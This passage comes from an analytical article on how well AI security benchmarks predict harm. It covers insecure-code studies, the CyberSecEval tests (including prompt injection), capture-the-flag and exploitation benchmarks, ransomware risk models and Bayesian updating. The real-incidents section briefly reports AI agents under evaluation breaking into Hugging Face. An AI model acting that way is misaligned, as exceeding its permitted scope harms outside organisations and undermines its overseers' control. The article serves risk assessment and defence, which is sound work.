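which gives 0.476 here, with a standard error of 1 / √(10 − 3), or 0.378. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.84. The study could not distinguish a useless benchmark from an excellent one.

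It would also have only about a 24% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so any significant result would overstate the expected 0.44. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers need

number of models = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.476)<sup>2</sup> + 3 ≈ 38

The reliabilities are assumptions. The two task sets of von Arx and colleagues have a correlation above 0.9, which suggests that a benchmark's reliability can be higher than 0.8, at least when the models range from weak to strong. Reliability would be lower for a handful of leading models, because they differ less from one another.

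The outcome's reliability depends on how much code the testers examine. Suppose models average 10 confirmed flaws per 1,000 changes, and their true rates have a standard deviation of about 3.2. In a sample of 1,000 changes, chance adds a standard deviation of √10, also about 3.2. Half of the variance in the measured rates then reflects real differences between models, so the reliability is 0.5. Examining 4,000 changes per model would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the expected correlation to 0.56, and the study would need only 23 models instead of 38. But the testers would have to examine 92,000 changes in total instead of 38,000, so adding models requires less testing than adding changes per model, as long as enough models exist.

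Finding enough may be difficult, because models from one family aren't independent. They share training data and methods, so a second model from the same company adds less information than one from a different company. As a rough guide, researchers can divide the number of models by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*<sub>score</sub> × *c*<sub>outcome</sub>

where *m* is the average number of models per family, and each *c* is the correlation between members of the same family on that measure. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families, or about 4.6 per family. If both correlations were 0.7, those 32 models would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. A study that needs 38 independent models would need about 105 models with the same family structure. Desai and colleagues allowed for this problem by resampling whole families, instead of single models, when they calculated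 their intervals. A prediction study should do the same.

### When models change faster than flaws appear

One objection is that the results would arrive too late. MiniMax released its M2.5 model 54 days after M2.1, but people may take years to find the flaws in a piece of code. By the time researchers had counted the flaws, few developers would still be using the models that wrote the code.

Old models can provide useful evidence because the study tests the benchmark, not the models. If scores have predicted flaws across several generations of models, they will probably have some predictive value for the next one. The relationship could weaken as test items leak into training data. Automatically generated tasks could help, since von Arx and colleagues' pipeline produces a new scenario in about two hours for less than $4. But scores on new tasks may not mean the same as scores on old ones,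 as Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop from 60% to 36% illustrates, so researchers would have to run some models on both sets.

Researchers could also study coding tools instead of models. A tool may keep its name and users through several model upgrades, which gives flaws enough time to come to light. Researchers would compare each tool's flaw rate over a year or two with the average benchmark score of the models it ran, weighted by use. However, this approach makes the problem of small samples worse. Ten tools would give the same uninformative interval as ten models, and each tool's own features would also affect the results.

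An audit with planted flaws seems more promising. Testers would attack a random sample of changes within weeks of merging, rather than waiting for outsiders to find the flaws. To estimate how many flaws the testers miss, the researchers would add known ones to copies of the code. If testers find 24 of 40 planted flaws and 30 real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is 30 / 0.6, or 50. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone gives a plausible range of about 41 to 67. The estimate also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and will be too low if they are harder to find.

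Short-term outcomes take even less work to measure. Researchers could count the security flaws that reviewers catch before merging, or the security fixes that developers make within 30 days. But flaws found quickly may be mostly the obvious ones, so a model that makes fewer but subtler mistakes could look safer than it is. Researchers could check for this by collecting 30-day counts for every model, auditing the code of a few, and comparing how the two methods rank those few.

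## Judging benchmarks of cyber-attack ability

When a model builds the unsubscribe page's query by joining strings, it leaves a flaw that someone else could exploit. Benchmarks of attack ability instead give the model a target, such as another company's unsubscribe page, and record whether it can break in.

A model can pose a risk as a coding assistant but not as an attacker, or the reverse. A weak model may routinely write insecure code without being able to exploit any of it, whereas a strong one may write safe queries by default and still exploit other people's unsafe ones when asked. The risks also fall on different people. Insecure code endangers users of the software the model helped write, while attack ability endangers anyone whose systems an attacker can reach, including people who never use AI.

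### Five tests under one label

People often call both properties "cyber risk", and some test suites test for both. CyberSecEval began with secure-coding items and requests for help with attacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added three more tests.

| Test | What the model receives | Result that suggests more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure coding | An ordinary programming request | It writes insecure code more often |
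| Help with attacks | A request to assist an attack | It agrees more often |
| Exploitation | A short program with a flaw | It exploits more of the programs |
| Prompt injection | Text meant to override its developer's instructions | It breaks the instructions more often |
| Interpreter abuse | A request to misuse the computer on which it runs code | It agrees more often |

Only the exploitation test measures attack ability. The test of help with attacks measures willingness, because a second language model judges whether the first one complied. A model that refused every request would get a perfect result on that test, but it could still be a capable attacker if someone removed its refusals. Such a model would also be useless to defenders, so Bhatt and colleagues added a measure of how often a model refuses harmless security questions.

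An average of the five results would be hard to interpret. In 2024, most models failed the exploitation tasks, but those with broad programming ability did better. A new model that programs better may write safer code and also exploit more programs, and the two changes would partly cancel out in the average.

Researchers classify these benchmarks differently. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, list SeCodePLT as a test of attack generation, although other researchers use it to test secure coding. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, exclude CyberSecEval from their review of attack benchmarks because they consider it a test of the models' own security. A good score on a "cyber benchmark" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to do.

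### What each format leaves out

The simplest benchmarks, such as CyberMetric and SecQA, are multiple-choice quizzes about security. They test knowledge, but a model that can define a vulnerability may be unable to exploit one.

In a *capture-the-flag* puzzle, the organisers hide a secret string in a system, and players prove they broke in by retrieving it. Cybench has 40 such puzzles in areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics, and ranks their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. Success is easy to check, but the mix of puzzles differs from real attacks. According to Happe and Cito, only 19 of the 200 tasks in the NYU CTF collection involve breaking into web applications. They point out that *penetration testers*, whom companies hire to break into their systems, mostly look for faulty settings and known vulnerabilities. Companies usually leave forensics to other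 specialists, and writing new exploits matters more to security researchers.

Other benchmarks use real vulnerabilities. In BountyBench, the model must detect, exploit or patch 40 vulnerabilities taken from programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. In CyberGym, the model gets a whole software project and must produce an input that triggers a known flaw, without being told where the flaw is. These tasks are more realistic than puzzles, but the testers know that every target is vulnerable. If a model could exploit 30% of such targets and one in 20 real systems had a comparable flaw, it would get into 1.5% of systems picked at random.

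Simulated networks come closest to a complete attack, because the model has to get through several machines to reach its goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has one that takes 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could not retry would finish all 32 in only 19% of attempts (0.95<sup>32</sup>). At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. A model can therefore do well on isolated tasks and still rarely complete an attack, and a small improvement in reliability can greatly increase how often it finishes one.

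Zhuo and colleagues compiled the best published scores in February 2026.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag puzzles | 55% |
| NYU CTF | Capture-the-flag puzzles | 22% |
| AutoPenBench | Breaking into single machines | 54.5% |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting catalogued vulnerabilities | 12.5% |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws in large projects | 28.9% |

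These scores were already dated when the list came out, and they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The Cybench figure matches the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of the same puzzles in 2024. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Given how fast scores rose, Cybench is probably saturated or close to it. The low scores on CVE-Bench and CyberGym left more room for improvement, but that may no longer be true.

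Competition results depend heavily on difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. It also reports that a system in a US government competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

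### Reasons a score may overstate the risk

Some benchmarks give the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. Cybench has an optional mode that splits each puzzle into questions, such as which file contains the passwords. A correct answer brings up the next question, which guides the model toward the solution. Scores from this mode help show where a model gets stuck, but they aren't comparable with unguided scores.

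Contamination can raise scores too. People publish walk-throughs of old puzzles, and Happe and Cito expect every public test to end up in training data eventually. Some researchers use only vulnerabilities published after a model's training data ends. This doesn't fully work, because information about a flaw can circulate before its official publication. It also excludes older flaws, which still matter because many companies run old software. Memorising how to exploit an old flaw undermines a test of reasoning, but it is a real ability if thousands of systems still have that flaw. Happe and Cito recommend changing user names, passwords and file locations for each run, so that a model can't simply repeat a published answer.

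Most tests of cyber-attack ability have no active defender who could notice the attack and respond. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers, published up to May 2025, that describe 18 AI attack systems and the tests used to evaluate them. None of the tests had such a defender, and all but two had single machines as targets. Real attacks can also fail by chance or crash the target, which may alert the owner and block the attacker's next step. Test designers tend to remove such accidents because they want repeatable results.

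Some tests also give the model an advantage by letting it read the target's source code. Bengio and colleagues report that results from these tests do not reliably carry over to systems whose code is hidden. Many attackers cannot read their target's code, although plenty of widely used software is open source.

Comparisons with older tools can make a model look more impressive than it is. One common web scanner stops after a minute in its default automatic mode, so a model that beats it under those settings may have beaten a scan that was mostly unfinished.

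### Reasons a score may understate it

A model's score depends on the instructions and tools that testers give it, just as a coding agent's does. Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups built better software around some models and got more attack ability out of them than tests before release had shown. An attacker who spends months on such software could also get more out of a model than a tester who has a week.

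Time limits have a similar effect. In the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, some tests stopped the model after 15 steps and others after 60. The usual number of attempts was five. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so five failures don't show that the task is beyond its ability.

Automatic scoring can miss progress too. Some tests give partial credit when the model uses specific commands that an expert listed in advance. A newer model that does the same job with a newer tool may not get that credit. Happe and Cito advise testers to check the result of each step instead.

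Most tests make the model work alone, but real attackers can step in when it gets stuck. Suppose a model completes nine of ten steps in an attack but always fails the seventh, which a person could do in a few minutes. Its score for complete attacks is zero, yet it would save an attacker most of the work.

Attackers can also afford to fail, as Zhuo and colleagues stress. They need only

success rate > cost per attempt / gain per success

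to make a profit. If an attempt costs $5 and a success brings in $1,000, anything above 0.5% is profitable. A model with a success rate of 1% would look harmless on a benchmark of 40 tasks, where it would probably solve none, but 5,000 attempts against similar targets would produce about 50 successes.

These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. A score earned with guidance on an undefended machine may overstate the risk to a bank and understate the risk to thousands of neglected websites. Companies can also use the same model to find and repair their own flaws before anyone exploits them, so the effect of a higher score on total harm depends partly on whether attackers or defenders use the model first.

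### Turning a score into a probability

Risk models try to bridge the distance between a benchmark and actual harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for nine kinds of attack, one of which is ransomware against a small company. The attackers steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand money. The paper divides the attack into steps, such as getting in, running code and spreading to other machines, and assumes that the attack succeeds only if every step does:

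P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 if step 2 succeeded) × …

The paper's most likely value for the chance of getting in without AI is 60%. Multiplying this by the values for the other technical steps gives the whole attack a 6.4% chance of success. With 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, and a loss of about $0.8 million per success, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

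The paper uses BountyBench to estimate the chance that attackers get in, because the benchmark includes tasks on exploiting internet-facing software. Estimators read a description of the hardest task that a hypothetical AI system can solve, then judge how likely attackers would be to get in with that system's help. The table shows their estimates. The last column is calculated by changing only the chance of getting in.

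| | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 25% | 60% | 90% | 6.4% |
| AI at the best level of 2025 (12.5% of BountyBench) | 18% | 66% | 93% | 7.1% |
| AI that saturates BountyBench | 25% | 77% | 92% | 8.2% |

Going from no useful AI to a saturated benchmark raises the expected loss from $102 million to about $130 million through this step. The uncertainty is much larger than this increase. For the AI of 2025, the low and high estimates for getting in would put the success rate of the whole attack between 1.9% and 9.9%. The low estimate is also lower with AI than without it, which is odd because attackers could choose not to use AI.

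This calculation is simplified. In the full model, AI can also affect the other steps, as well as the number of attackers, how often they try and how much damage they do. The paper draws values for all of these 100,000 times from the estimators' ranges, because multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the average outcome. It advises against using the exact results for decisions.

Nearly every stage requires judgement. The 60% is an informed guess, because the paper's main source on vulnerabilities doesn't include how often attempts to exploit them succeed. Matching benchmarks to steps also takes judgement. BountyBench is a reasonable match for getting in, but neither benchmark fits the ransom negotiation. The paper uses Cybench there because of a weak connection: its cryptography puzzles may indicate how well an AI system could encrypt the victim's files, and good encryption may help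 the attackers negotiate.

The estimates with AI in the table come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security experts. For this one scenario, the researchers also invited 43 human experts, and nine took part. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by only 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human experts weren't always careful either. One gave a value a third as large as the starting figure, apparently without taking that figure into account.

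For two of the nine scenarios, the model estimates that the AI of 2025 *reduced* the risk. The simulated experts suggested one possible reason, which is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent reduction arose because they gave narrower uncertainty ranges than the starting estimates, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average.

### Combining a benchmark with other evidence

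Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of connected variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. The ransomware model is also a Bayesian network, but benchmark scores are its only direct evidence about what an AI system can do. Jackson and colleagues want to add exercises in which testers play the attackers, other evaluations, and information about real threats, and to update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Their example is phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money, a skill that exploitation benchmarks hardly measure.

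A small example with invented numbers shows how updating works. Suppose analysts start with a 20% probability that a new model would give criminals substantial help. A dangerous model would pass a certain benchmark 90% of the time, and a harmless one would pass it 45% of the time. If the model passes, the probability becomes

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 0.33

If the benchmark is saturated and both kinds of model always pass, a pass leaves the probability that the model is dangerous at 20%. Suppose 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would succeed in a realistic exercise against live defenders. If the model also succeeds in this exercise, the probability rises from 33% to 75%, provided the two tests don't share the same errors. The exercise is stronger evidence than the benchmark because harmless models seldom succeed in it.

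For attacks, the percentages in such a network will often be expert estimates. The network's advantage is that critics can see and dispute each one.

Companies already use test results to decide when a model needs stronger protections, though usually without this arithmetic. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the published thresholds and found that many were weakly connected to evidence. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, which Meta associates with the ability to solve complex capture-the-flag puzzles as reliably as a professional. A model with that ability is a concern, but the puzzles don't include the defenders who make such a network well protected.

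### Real attacks as the outcome

The natural check on these scores is whether models that do better on them cause more successful attacks. There are now several known cases:

- In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month.
- By November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign.
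- In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August.

The first two accounts come from Anthropic's investigations of how people misused its models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish by itself. The attack on Hugging Face made that statement out of date within six months.

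These cases show that AI systems can take part in serious attacks outside puzzles. They can't show how much risk a given score implies, because that requires a success rate, and incident reports rarely record failed attempts. The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work the AI did, not how often it succeeded. The coverage of cases is also uneven, because a company can investigate misuse of its own service but can't see what criminals do with a model they run on their own computers.

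It is just as hard to tell what would have happened without AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a 92.7% increase in the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families, but judge that AI's contribution to the wider rise in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. A rise in reported attacks may also partly reflect better detection. To measure AI's effect, analysts would need to know which model the attackers used, what help people gave it, and how similar attackers fared without AI.

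Even complete records might not provide an answer soon. In the ransomware example, AI's effect on getting in raised the success rate of the whole attack from 6.4% to 7.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need records of more than 20,000 attempts with AI and as many without it, but the example assumes only 2,000 attempts a year in total.

Controlled experiments would need far fewer attempts if the effect on a single step were large. Researchers could give some participants an AI system and others only ordinary tools, then compare how often each group gets into the same defended test network. Such trials are expensive, and nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for them. They also test only existing models, so a forecast for the next model would still rely on benchmark scores and expert judgement.
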